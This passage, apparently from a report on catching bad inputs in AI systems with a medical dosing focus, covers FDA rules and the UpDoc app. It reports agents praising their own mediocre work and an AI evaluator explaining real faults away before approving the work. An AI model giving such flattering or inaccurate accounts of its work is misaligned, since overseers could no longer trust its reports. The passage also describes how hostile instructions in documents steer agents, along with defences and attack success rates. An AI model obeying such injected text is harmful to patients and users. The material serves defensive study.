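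The count check would miss the failed laboratory lookup, because every query returns an empty list when the database is down, and 0 + 0 = 0. Another check from Dip and colleagues would work better here. It changes the filter's value and flags the result if the count stays the same. A patient with 40 recent results should have some normal ones, so a second empty list would reveal the fault.

Comparing the agent's final answer with its tool results would not help either. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that made this comparison and also intervened after visible errors. It cut the rate of fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when a tool had silently returned incomplete data. Those answers matched what the agent had received, just as "no abnormal results" matches an empty list.

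Some silent faults are easy to turn into explicit errors. Dip and colleagues found that 11 of 15 public research databases returned a normal-looking but wrong result for at least one plausible mistake, such as a misnamed filter. When agents worked from documentation that contained a wrong filter name, they gave wrong answers 89.8% of the time. A scaffold that rejected any parameter not on the database's published list reduced this to 21.0% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 70.8%. The check led to correct answers instead of abstentions because the model could use the rejection to fix the call.

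### Training a model to rank instructions

One defence against prompt injection is to train the model to give instructions different priority according to their source. OpenAI's order is system, developer, user and then tool, so text on a web page has the lowest priority. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule as a process of elimination:

1. Start with all possible responses.
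2. Keep only those that the highest-priority instructions allow.
3. Narrow the set further with each lower level, but ignore any instruction that would leave no response at all.

If the system message prohibits sending patient data outside the hospital and a web page contains a request for a copy, the model should ignore the request because the system message ranks above the web page. This ranking only applies when instructions conflict, so developers still have to state what the agent must not do.

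Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks with conflicting instructions, which another model made progressively harder. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure, so the model could not succeed by refusing everything.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness against people who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
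| Score on a science test | 83% | 83% |
| Preferred over OpenAI's o1 in chat | 71% | 66% |

The training greatly improved security but slightly reduced chat quality. The model still failed about 12% of tests with adaptive human attackers, which is too often if a single failure could release patient records.

### Keeping untrusted data from steering the agent

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't rely on the model to recognise hostile instructions. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how it works:

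1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps.
2. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted data and extracts the values that the program needs. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and attaches tags to each value, which it uses to track where data came from and where they may go.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the security policies.

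Suppose a doctor asks the agent to email a patient's results to the patient's GP. The planning model writes a program that fetches the results, finds the address and sends one email. A hostile document can't add a step to that program. It might cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong address, but a policy can prohibit sending patient data to any address that didn't come from the hospital's directory.

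*CaMeLoT* notes that an injection can still change the value of a variable. If a hostile document contains a false potassium result and the policies allow that value into a summary for the doctor, the doctor will see it. CaMeL controls what the agent does with data but doesn't check whether the data are true, so it would not catch the empty laboratory list either.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with hostile instructions in the data, while task performance remained comparable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as substantially more secure than filtering the available tools or marking untrusted text in the prompt, with a modest loss in completed tasks. Some loss is likely because the planning model must write the program before seeing the data. A request such as "do whatever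 this letter asks" fits the design badly because the letter is supposed to set the steps.

These results don't show whether CaMeL is more secure than a model trained to rank instructions, because the tests were different. A trained model may fail on any attack with some probability, whereas CaMeL reliably blocks whatever its policies prohibit. But someone has to write those policies, and a gap in them stays open until someone finds it.

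### The newest injection figures

Developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany their models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cites an August 2026 update in which about 0.05% of automated direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. In a direct attack, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. Indirect attacks, which place instructions in material the agent reads, succeeded much more often, at 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

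TechRepublic points out that these rates come from OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance of a real breach. But if each attempt independently had a 3.77% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later Anthropic system card, says that resistance to indirect injection improved again, but that Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at rejecting claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. In a hospital, for example, the scaffold can look up the authorisation in the hospital's records before it runs a tool, so that the action doesn't depend on whether the model accepted the claim.

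## Can one level stand in for the other?

Builders often add a check to a scaffold because a model once failed without it. When a better model comes out, they have to decide whether to keep the check. Some argue that good enough models will make most outside checks unnecessary. Others argue that no component should be the only check on its own work, however good it becomes.

### The case for removing outside checks

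Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), by Lance Martin, argues for stripping down the scaffold, which Anthropic calls a harness, because it encodes assumptions about what the model can't do, and those assumptions become outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold, so Anthropic added code that cleared the context. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer tended to finish early, and the code became "dead weight".

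A scaffold can also keep useful information from the model or bury it. When Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.6 filter its own tool results, the model's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. Similarly, an input gate that passes on only the fields it can validate might remove a nurse's note that gives the child's weight as 20 kg.

Every extra check adds false alarms too. If a gate and a model each flag 5% of good inputs, and their errors are unrelated, 9.75% of good inputs get at least one flag.

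In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 Latent Space interview, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he used to think developers had to build in an explicit model of other agents. He now thinks AI models develop this understanding by themselves as they grow. By the same reasoning, a future model might learn to question a child's weight without anyone building a check for it. Zhang, in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, bets the other way, on the intuition that people already underuse current models and pay too much attention to raw capability. Neither prediction shows whether checks for bad inputs will become redundant.

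The code that Anthropic removed made up for something the model did badly. A wristband scan instead supplies a fact that even a perfect model couldn't work out from the record. Martin also keeps some controls outside the model. The scaffold can require a user's confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse, because the model doesn't necessarily have information about where an application's security boundary lies.

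### A component as its own judge

The main objection to relying on the model alone is that the same fault may spoil both its answer and its warning. Suppose a hospital trains its dosing model on old records in which nurses often entered pounds as kilograms and nobody corrected them. The model learns that 44 kg is ordinary for a five-year-old, so it proposes 660 mg for a child recorded at that weight and gives no warning.

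*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this argument about software security. A model that tends to overlook a certain vulnerability when it writes code probably won't check for it when it reviews or tests the code either.

An engineer at Anthropic saw a related problem in agents that build whole applications. The agents praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate evaluator, also a Claude model, worked better, although its prompt needed several rounds of changes because at first it found real faults, then explained them away and approved the work. The engineer still found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

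The same engineer's experience also supports removing checks. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator became "unnecessary overhead" on tasks the model could do reliably alone, though it still helped with harder ones. Using an evaluator only for harder tasks is sensible when building software, but that rule is hard to apply to bad inputs, because a false weight doesn't make the dosing task any harder.

### The end-to-end argument

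Network designers faced a similar choice decades ago. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, considered a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The file can suffer damage on either disk, in either computer's memory or on the network. A network that checks every packet deals with only one of these threats, so the copying program still needs a complete check:

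1. The first computer stores a checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents.
2. After the transfer, the second computer reads the file back from its own disk and recalculates the checksum.
3. If the two checksums differ, the program sends the file again.

Once this check exists, the network's own checks only save time by making repeats rarer. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that some functions need the knowledge held at the ends of a system, so the layers in between can't perform them completely.

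Mittal writes of the paper, in the lecture slides *End-to-End Arguments and Design Philosophy*, that "everyone cites it as supporting their position". Someone who favours model-level detection can compare the gate to the network and the model to the copying program. On this view, only the model can judge whether the weight, the drug and the nurse's note fit, because only the model sees them together. The gate only avoids unnecessary runs of the model on blank forms.

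Someone who favours system-level detection can reply that the model is just another relay between the scale and the syringe. On this reading, the ends are the child and the dose the child receives, so a complete check has to compare those two, for example by weighing the child again before a nurse gives the drug.

Which reading is right depends on which component can check the input completely. If a nurse's note contradicts the weight field, the model can detect the conflict, but a simple rule can't because it can't interpret the note. If the weight came from another child's record and nothing contradicts it, neither the gate nor the model can detect the error, and someone has to weigh the child again.

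Saltzer and colleagues call their end-to-end argument "not an absolute rule". In a live phone call, the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a lost word, so the network doesn't have to be perfect. Someone playing back a recorded message can't do that, so it matters more that the message is recorded accurately. Similarly, a late check on a child's weight works well while the child is still in the department, but much less well once the child has gone home.

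In *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”*, Moors adds trust as a criterion for where to put a function. This criterion counts against using the model to check for hostile inputs. The attacker's text may change the model's behaviour, so the model's own judgement that the text is harmless is weak evidence.

### Two layers and 1,000 bad inputs

Suppose 1,000 bad inputs arrive at a system whose pipeline catches 80% of them and whose model catches 70%. The pipeline misses 200. What happens to those depends on how far the two sets of misses overlap:

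- inputs that get through = inputs the pipeline misses × share of those that the model also misses

| Overlap between the misses | Share of the 200 that the model also misses | Inputs that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 |
| As much as chance predicts (independent misses) | 30% | 60 |
| Complete | 100% | 200 |

If the gate catches every bad input that the model would catch, the model adds nothing to the pipeline, even though it would catch 700 of the 1,000 by itself. A hospital therefore needs to know the model's catch rate on bad inputs that have passed the gate, not just its overall rate of 70%.

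Misses can overlap without a shared defect because some inputs are hard for both levels to catch. Suppose 800 of the inputs are easy, such as blanks and impossible values, and 200 are hard, such as plausible weights from other children's records. The pipeline misses 5% of the easy inputs and 80% of the hard ones. The model misses 15% and 90%. The totals are the same as before, 200 and 300. But if the misses are independent within each group, 6 easy inputs and 144 hard ones get past both levels, for a total of 150 instead of 60.

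### Programs that fail together

Engineers once hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. The method depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar signals justified launching a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 tests.

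Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. Each program was very reliable on its own, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of them. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. Some programmers had made the same mistake. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, they checked for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot about 180 degrees.

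Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and got a similar result. It tested 48 programs from five agent systems, in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many of the failures came from one geometrical mistake that different agents made, and it appeared in all three languages.

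Redundancy still helped, although a majority vote can't remove a mistake that two of three programs share. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Most of the gain came from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times, but at the 95th percentile the count fell only from 429 to 419.

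### Do language models miss the same things?

Using models from different companies may not give a hospital independent checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies. These figures can't be used directly in the two-layer calculation because they don't measure how often both models are wrong at once.

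*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) did measure that. Nine models judged the same 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independence would predict fewer than one. A standard formula turns such overlap into a number of independent votes:

- effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

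Adding models can make the result worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer, but the vote didn't always select it.

People may make more varied errors than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range between human forecasters. However, these were older models. The human forecasters also had biases similar to the models' across five topics before ChatGPT's launch, so a human reviewer is not automatically independent of the model.

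*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports the measurement closest to the two-layer calculation. It tested checks that screen an agent's actions before they run, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. One check was a set of rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
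|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

This is good evidence for combining different kinds of check, though Yang stresses that the data don't establish independence. The experiment also had no attacker who adapted to the checks. Both kinds of check were outside the working model, so the experiment doesn't show how often a rule and the agent itself miss the same problem.

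A check that rarely overlaps with the others can still perform poorly. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud systems and other areas they weren't written for. Yang also found that adding cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that any panel of three models had missed.

The advantage of mixing rules with models may shrink if models write the rules. *Bounded Loops* (2026) warns that a model with a blind spot will leave a case out of its work and then write a checker that doesn't look for that case. It cites an experiment in which one instance of a model handed work to another. Both instances failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed.

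Shared definitions are another risk. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two programs, written in different languages with different data structures, that checked counts of satellites. They agreed on seven published counts, but three of those were wrong because both programs had imported the same misreading of the catalogue's status codes. A gate and a dosing model could also fail together if a new scale sent pounds to a field that both treat as kilograms. An adult's weight might still fall within the normal range for both.

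### Runtime assurance

Aerospace engineers have a method for using a component that performs well but that nobody can prove safe. In runtime assurance, a simple verified monitor can override a complex controller. *GURU* (2026) traces the idea from the Simplex architecture, published in 2001, to aircraft and spacecraft. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains, the design has three parts:

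- A high-performance controller normally runs the system but comes with no guarantee of safety.
- A safe controller is simpler and can handle dangerous situations.
- A monitor decides when to switch from the first controller to the second.

According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), this design is meant to make the safety case depend on the gate, so that developers can retrain or replace the model without making a new case each time. But the paper says that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions this requires.

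A monitor is most independent when it does not rely on the component it monitors. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) says that designers usually prohibit monitors from using the output of machine-learning components. Because the limited performance of monitors constrains the whole system, the paper works out conditions under which a monitor can use that output safely.

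Part of this approach would work for the dosing model. A monitor could limit a single dose of acetaminophen by age, without reading the recorded weight. A limit of 435 mg, the full dose for a 29 kg child, would be enough for at least 95% of five-year-olds. It would block the 660 mg order despite the false weight. But it would allow the 360 mg order based on another child's weight and block the correct dose for a few very heavy children. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in robots, where the main controller is limited by the region that engineers can certify as safe.

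The aircraft analogy fails in medicine when the monitor has to hand over control. An aircraft's safe controller can keep it flying, but medicine has no fallback that is safe for every patient. Even withholding a drug can do harm, as it did in the warfarin trial that researchers ended early.

Many medical decisions also lack a boundary that a monitor could verify. A dose can have a limit, but no formula separates a safe diagnosis from an unsafe one. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes this distinction for agents that change cloud systems. Runtime shields usually enforce formal limits, while checks on what a change means are probabilistic. A hospital's monitor also usually reads the same record as the model, whereas an aircraft's monitor can have its own sensors.

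### When each owner relies on the other

Saltzer and colleagues describe a failure at MIT caused by programmers relying on someone else's check. A network checked data on each hop between gateways, the computers that linked its parts. Knowing this, programmers assumed their transfers were reliable, but nothing protected the data while a gateway stored them. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. This corrupted an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

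Two layers of anomaly detection could weaken each other if the people responsible for each rely on the other. A hospital might drop a rule because the manufacturer advertises a model that detects inconsistent records. The manufacturer might put less effort into that ability because hospitals have input gates. Suppose the pipeline's catch rate falls from 80% to 60% and the model's from 70% to 50%. Even if the misses are independent, 200 of 1,000 bad inputs now get through both layers, as many as the pipeline alone would have missed at its original rate.

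A hospital can check for this by testing each level with the other switched off, then testing both together. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that these tests should use the working model's own errors, because a checker can be very good at catching random errors and still miss the ones this model tends to make.

Removing a check requires the same care. The Anthropic engineer first cut the scaffold back radically, but couldn't match its earlier performance or tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. Even this method could mislead when bad inputs are rare, because none may arrive during the trial. The hospital would have to insert some deliberately.

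### Which level for which input?

The table shows which level is better placed to catch each kind of bad input, and what the other level can add.

| Kind of bad input | Better placed | Why | What the other level can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt or missing | System | A rule reliably finds blanks, error codes and wrong formats | The model can notice a gap in free text that no rule covers |
| Well-formed but false | System, if it has separate evidence | A scale, a wristband or an earlier record can expose the error | The model can notice that a note contradicts a field |
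| Out-of-distribution | Model, for subtle cases | The mismatch is with what this model learned, and its features may reveal it | A separate classifier can catch obvious cases, such as the wrong body part |
| Outside the intended use | System | A person set the limit, and a rule can often check it against the record | The model can recognise an unsuitable request written in ordinary language |
| Hostile | System | Limits on actions hold even if the attack fools the model | Training can reduce the number of attacks that get as far as those limits |

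## What does the FDA ask for, and from whom?

The FDA regulates finished medical devices, which can include both a model and the pipeline around it, and it doesn't tell manufacturers which of the two should catch bad inputs. Its 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, defines a model as a mathematical construct that makes predictions from new data, and an AI-enabled device as the whole product. If a company sells a dosing model with its own input gate, the FDA reviews them together, but that review doesn't cover a gate that a hospital adds later.

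### Which rules are binding?

Much of what the FDA publishes about AI devices is advice. In its guidance, "should" means the agency recommends something but doesn't require it, and a company can take another approach if it satisfies the law.

| Document | Binding? | What it covers here |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law | Yes | Which software counts as a device |
| Quality and reporting regulations | Yes | Risk analysis, design testing, reports of deaths and serious injuries |
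| Final guidance on decision support (January 2026) and on change plans (August 2025) | No | How the FDA interprets the law |
| Draft guidance on AI devices (January 2025) | No | Inputs, testing and monitoring |
| Discussion paper on generative AI (August 2026) | No | Ideas and questions for public comment |

The 2025 document was still a draft in October 2026, and the FDA planned to finalise it within the year. Companies have a reason to follow it anyway, because FDA reviewers can ask for more information before they let a device onto the market.

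Manufacturers' duty to analyse a device's risks is the binding requirement that comes closest to covering bad inputs. In a 1996 notice, which it quotes in the draft, the FDA wrote that it expected manufacturers to identify hazards "in both normal and fault conditions", including hazards from user error, and to reduce any unacceptable risk. Since February 2026, the quality regulations have mostly incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which the FDA considers substantially similar to its earlier requirements.

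A nurse who types pounds into a kilogram field is making a foreseeable error, so a company that sells a dosing device should include that error in its analysis. The company can still choose the remedy, for example by building an input gate, training the model to flag the weight or putting a warning in the manual. A gate that holds the order is much stronger protection than a warning, but the FDA's draft counts labelling among the possible controls.

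### When the clinician is the check

Some software that recommends treatment isn't a device at all, so device rules don't apply to it. Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, clinical decision support (CDS) software is exempt if it meets all four of the criteria discussed in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's briefing:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals.
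2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets those professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The chest X-ray and retinal tools described earlier fail the first criterion because they analyse images. A tool that drafts a child's dose from the medical record could meet all four.

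The fourth criterion relies on the clinician to catch bad inputs. The FDA's current interpretation is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a version from earlier in the same month. National Law Review explains that the software should give the clinician relevant patient information, including what is known and unknown. Missing or corrupt inputs clearly belong among the unknowns.

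For the five-year-old, a good screen would show the age, the recorded weight of 44 kg, the 15 mg/kg rule and the resulting dose of 660 mg. It would also show that the hospital has no earlier weight on record. A careful doctor could spot the error from that screen. The same screen would not help with the 24 kg weight from another child's record, because everything on it would look normal.

The criterion requires only that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The doctors in Bokser's case could have looked at the toddler's weight, but probably didn't. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions often misled even very experienced radiologists. The exemption therefore relies on clinicians' review, which often fails, and the FDA can't require another safeguard for exempt software.

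Time pressure can bring software back under device regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), another law firm's briefing, explains that the FDA now treats time-critical use as a reason a clinician may be unable to review a recommendation independently. Presumably an order for a drug to stop a seizure is time-critical and an order for a routine painkiller isn't. But the FDA has not defined the term, so a company whose software drafts both kinds of order can't be sure whether the FDA would consider its use time-critical.

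The FDA also chooses not to enforce device rules in a grey area. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* advises companies to examine their software's inputs carefully when they work out whether it qualifies. It also describes the fourth criterion as difficult for developers, who have to explain a recommendation well enough for a clinician to check it without revealing proprietary information.

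### What the draft guidance covers on inputs

The 2025 draft describes what a company should include in its application to sell software that is a medical device. Several of the recommendations concern inputs. Some of the information goes into the labelling, which users also see, and some goes only into the technical documents for the FDA.

| Possible problem | What the company should provide | Where it goes |
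|---|---|---|
| A scan from an unsuitable machine, or made with the wrong settings | A list of compatible equipment, or a specification, and the acceptable acquisition protocols | Labelling |
| Badly prepared data | The steps users must take, and the skills and training they need | Labelling |
| A lost input that may stop the device from producing a result | An explanation of how the loss could affect performance | Labelling |
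| Data that don't mean what the device expects | Instructions for ensuring that the data are compatible and appropriate | Labelling |
| An input of poor quality | The quality-control criteria or algorithms, and how they fit the intended patients and setting | Technical documents |

The FDA's example of a mismatch in meaning is a field called "sex". A hospital and a manufacturer may both use that name, but one may record sex at birth and the other self-reported sex. Every value would pass a check on format or range. The same could happen with weight if a hospital's system stored pounds and the device expected kilograms. Finding the mismatch during installation would protect every later patient, but only if hospital staff follow the manufacturer's instructions.

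The recommendation on lost inputs applies when a loss may prevent the device from producing a result, as when a scan fails to arrive. It doesn't cover a more dangerous case, in which the device silently replaces a patient's missing weight with an average and calculates a dose. The company should describe such processing to the FDA, but that description belongs in the technical documents, which a nurse would probably never read.

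The quality-control criteria can include AI-based checks and checks from other companies, so the draft covers detection in the model and in the system around it equally, as long as the manufacturer has put it in the device. The Thai clinics that had no room they could darken show why the FDA wants quality criteria to match the setting where the device is used. A company that tested its quality filter only in dark rooms could describe the filter accurately and still leave such a clinic unprepared.

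The draft's sections on the model, risk and monitoring set no minimum sensitivity or maximum false-alarm rate for an input check. This is understandable, because a rate that suits a retinal photograph may be wrong for a seizure drug. But hospitals therefore can't assume that a device's quality filter works well.

### Testing with realistic inputs

Manufacturers can remove incorrect, duplicate or incomplete records from their training data. For test data, the FDA recommends only processing that matches what the device will meet in real use. Otherwise, a company could make a device look better by deleting bad inputs from the test data.

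Suppose a company collects 1,000 retinal photographs, removes 200 blurred ones and finds that its device is right on 95% of the remaining 800. If the finished device also rejects those 200, the 95% figure is fair, but it should be reported with the rejection rate. If the device accepts them and is right on half of them, its accuracy on all 1,000 is (760 + 100) ÷ 1,000 = 86%.

The FDA also recommends testing whether a device can handle reasonably foreseeable changes in its inputs. The extent of testing depends on the risk. Results should cover important subgroups, including different equipment and, where relevant, users of different skill levels. A company could follow this advice by inserting weights in pounds into otherwise normal records.

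Many devices assist a clinician instead of acting alone, and for these the FDA may want evidence on how the clinician and the device perform together. In medical imaging, the usual method is a reader study, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the device. A reader study that uses only good images can show whether the device improves diagnosis, but it would have to include some wrong images to show whether clinicians notice when the device has processed one.

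### Monitoring after launch

A device can perform worse after launch even if nobody changes it, because its patients or data sources change. The FDA recommends that manufacturers monitor for such changes. A monitoring plan could cover shifts in the input data, missing values, duplicate records and mismatched data types, such as text in a field for numbers. It could also cover changes in how people use the device.

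These checks would find a broken connection that leaves every weight blank. They would also find an update that made a hospital send every weight in pounds, because the average child would appear 2.2 times as heavy. They would miss a single entry of 44 kg, which is a valid number and barely moves the average, so monitoring can't replace a check on each input.

Whether a company has to submit a monitoring plan depends on its route to market:

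- In a 510(k) application, the company argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA generally doesn't require a plan unless the rules for that type of device include one.
- In a De Novo request, the company asks the FDA to classify a new type of device. The FDA can make monitoring a requirement for that type.
- In a premarket approval application, which is for the highest-risk devices, the FDA can make a plan a condition of approval.

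Manufacturers must monitor a device's performance and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, whichever route the device took to market. These reports rarely contain enough detail to identify a bad input.

The FDA acknowledges in the draft that manufacturers can't completely control the environments where hospitals use their devices. If safe use depends on monitoring by the hospital, the labelling should describe the monitoring tools and how to use them. The hospital's role is therefore set by the manufacturer's instructions. If those instructions don't cover a new scanner or a change in how nurses record weight, the manufacturer may not learn of the change until performance has fallen.

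### Changing an input check

Suppose clinics complain that a retinal device rejects too many photographs, and the manufacturer wants to loosen the device's image-quality threshold. If the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer would normally need to submit a new 510(k) application.

Under a predetermined change control plan, a company describes a change in advance, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The company can then make the change without a new application, provided that it follows the plan. The FDA's August 2025 guidance recommends that the plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

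For the retinal device, the plan could state how far the threshold may move and how accurate the device must be on the photographs it would newly accept. Testing only photographs that the old threshold accepted would not measure that accuracy. A plan for a stricter threshold would need a different requirement, such as a limit on how many usable photographs the device rejects.

The guidance isn't binding, but a company's authorised plan has legal force. In a December 2025 clearance letter, the FDA (2025) told the maker of an insulin app that a significant departure from its plan would require a new application. Failing to submit one would make the product "adulterated" and "misbranded", both terms for violations of device law.

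Some devices let hospitals adjust settings such as alert thresholds. In the 2025 draft, the FDA recommends that companies explain who may change these settings and how users can tell which setting is active. Without that information, a doctor who moves between two hospitals might not know that the same device accepts blurred photographs at one and rejects them at the other.

### UpDoc: a conversation around a fixed protocol

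The letter concerned UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists it as a drug dose calculator that the agency cleared 85 days after it received the application. According to the summary that accompanies the FDA letter, it works like this:

1. A clinician enters a treatment plan with the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rules for changing the dose.
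2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin doses by typing, chatting or speaking. Glucose readings can also come directly from a meter.
3. A separate clinical service applies the clinician's rules to these data and calculates the next dose.
4. The app gives the patient the new dose, or tells the patient to contact the clinician, eat something sweet or seek medical help.

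The app has several defences against bad or unexpected inputs. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan covers the symptom, the app may lock or change the dose. By default, the dose can rise or fall by no more than 20% at a time, and repeated decreases trigger a clinician review.

The 20% limit applies even if nothing detects the bad input. Suppose a patient takes 20 units of insulin and reports a glucose reading of 110 mg/dL, which is in the normal target range, but the app records 210. The protocol might then raise the dose, but to no more than 24 units. If the error recurred, three increases could take the dose to almost 35 units, unless the clinician's maximum dose or a report of symptoms stopped the increases first.

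*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, describes UpDoc as a conversational layer around a fixed clinical protocol. It argues that the main danger is that the language model will extract the wrong facts from the conversation, rather than that it will invent a dose. For instance, if a patient says "I've been a bit shaky", the software might not record a symptom. The lock would then never activate, even though the clinical service had followed its rules.

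The public documents don't show how often this happens. The company tested the software, its cybersecurity and whether people could use it safely, but did no clinical testing. Neither the company's summary nor the FDA's gives a figure for how accurately the app records what patients say.

### What UpDoc may change without asking again

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a change plan that lets UpDoc add ways to enter data, such as a new glucose monitor, without a new application. After any change, the same inputs must always lead to the same dose under a given treatment plan. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, and the software must convert units without error.

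The last condition addresses the diabetes version of the child's weight error. Some meters report glucose in mmol/L and others in mg/dL, and the same reading is about 18 times larger in mg/dL. The exact-match condition is less reassuring because it shows only that the software copied the number correctly, and the patient may have typed the wrong number.

The plan also allows the company to change its definitions of symptoms, such as what counts as a sign of low blood sugar. The company's summary restricts these changes to ones that "do not alter clinical decision logic", and each must pass tests set in advance. But even if the dosing rules stay the same, a new definition could affect whether a patient's report locks the app or only changes the dose, so the tests should include the vague descriptions that patients really give.

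### Has the FDA cleared a language model?

According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that it had the first FDA-cleared software in which patients interact with large language models.

The FDA's two UpDoc documents don't confirm this. They refer to a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" but never mention artificial intelligence or a language model. Innolitics notes that 2024 press reports linked UpDoc's technology to GPT-4 and Google models, but it could not tell whether the June announcement concerned this clearance or a newer one.

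Even if UpDoc uses a language model, the FDA cleared it to calculate doses under fixed rules, and the conversation only collects data for that calculation. The version the FDA reviewed may not have used a large language model. The documents firmly support only the narrower claim that the FDA cleared a fixed dosing protocol with a conversational front end.

In the 2025 draft, the FDA recommends that companies state in a device's labelling that it uses AI and explain how. A hospital considering UpDoc should ask for that explanation, including which model processes patients' words and what happens when the model changes.

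### Proposed tests for generative AI

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, more directly addresses the kinds of failure described in earlier sections. It proposes testing devices somewhat the way doctors are tested, with standard examinations followed by evidence from realistic practice.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the ten areas that the examinations could cover, five of which are particularly relevant to bad inputs.

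| Area | What tests would examine | A case it could include |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Follow-up questions and premature conclusions | A record with no weight |
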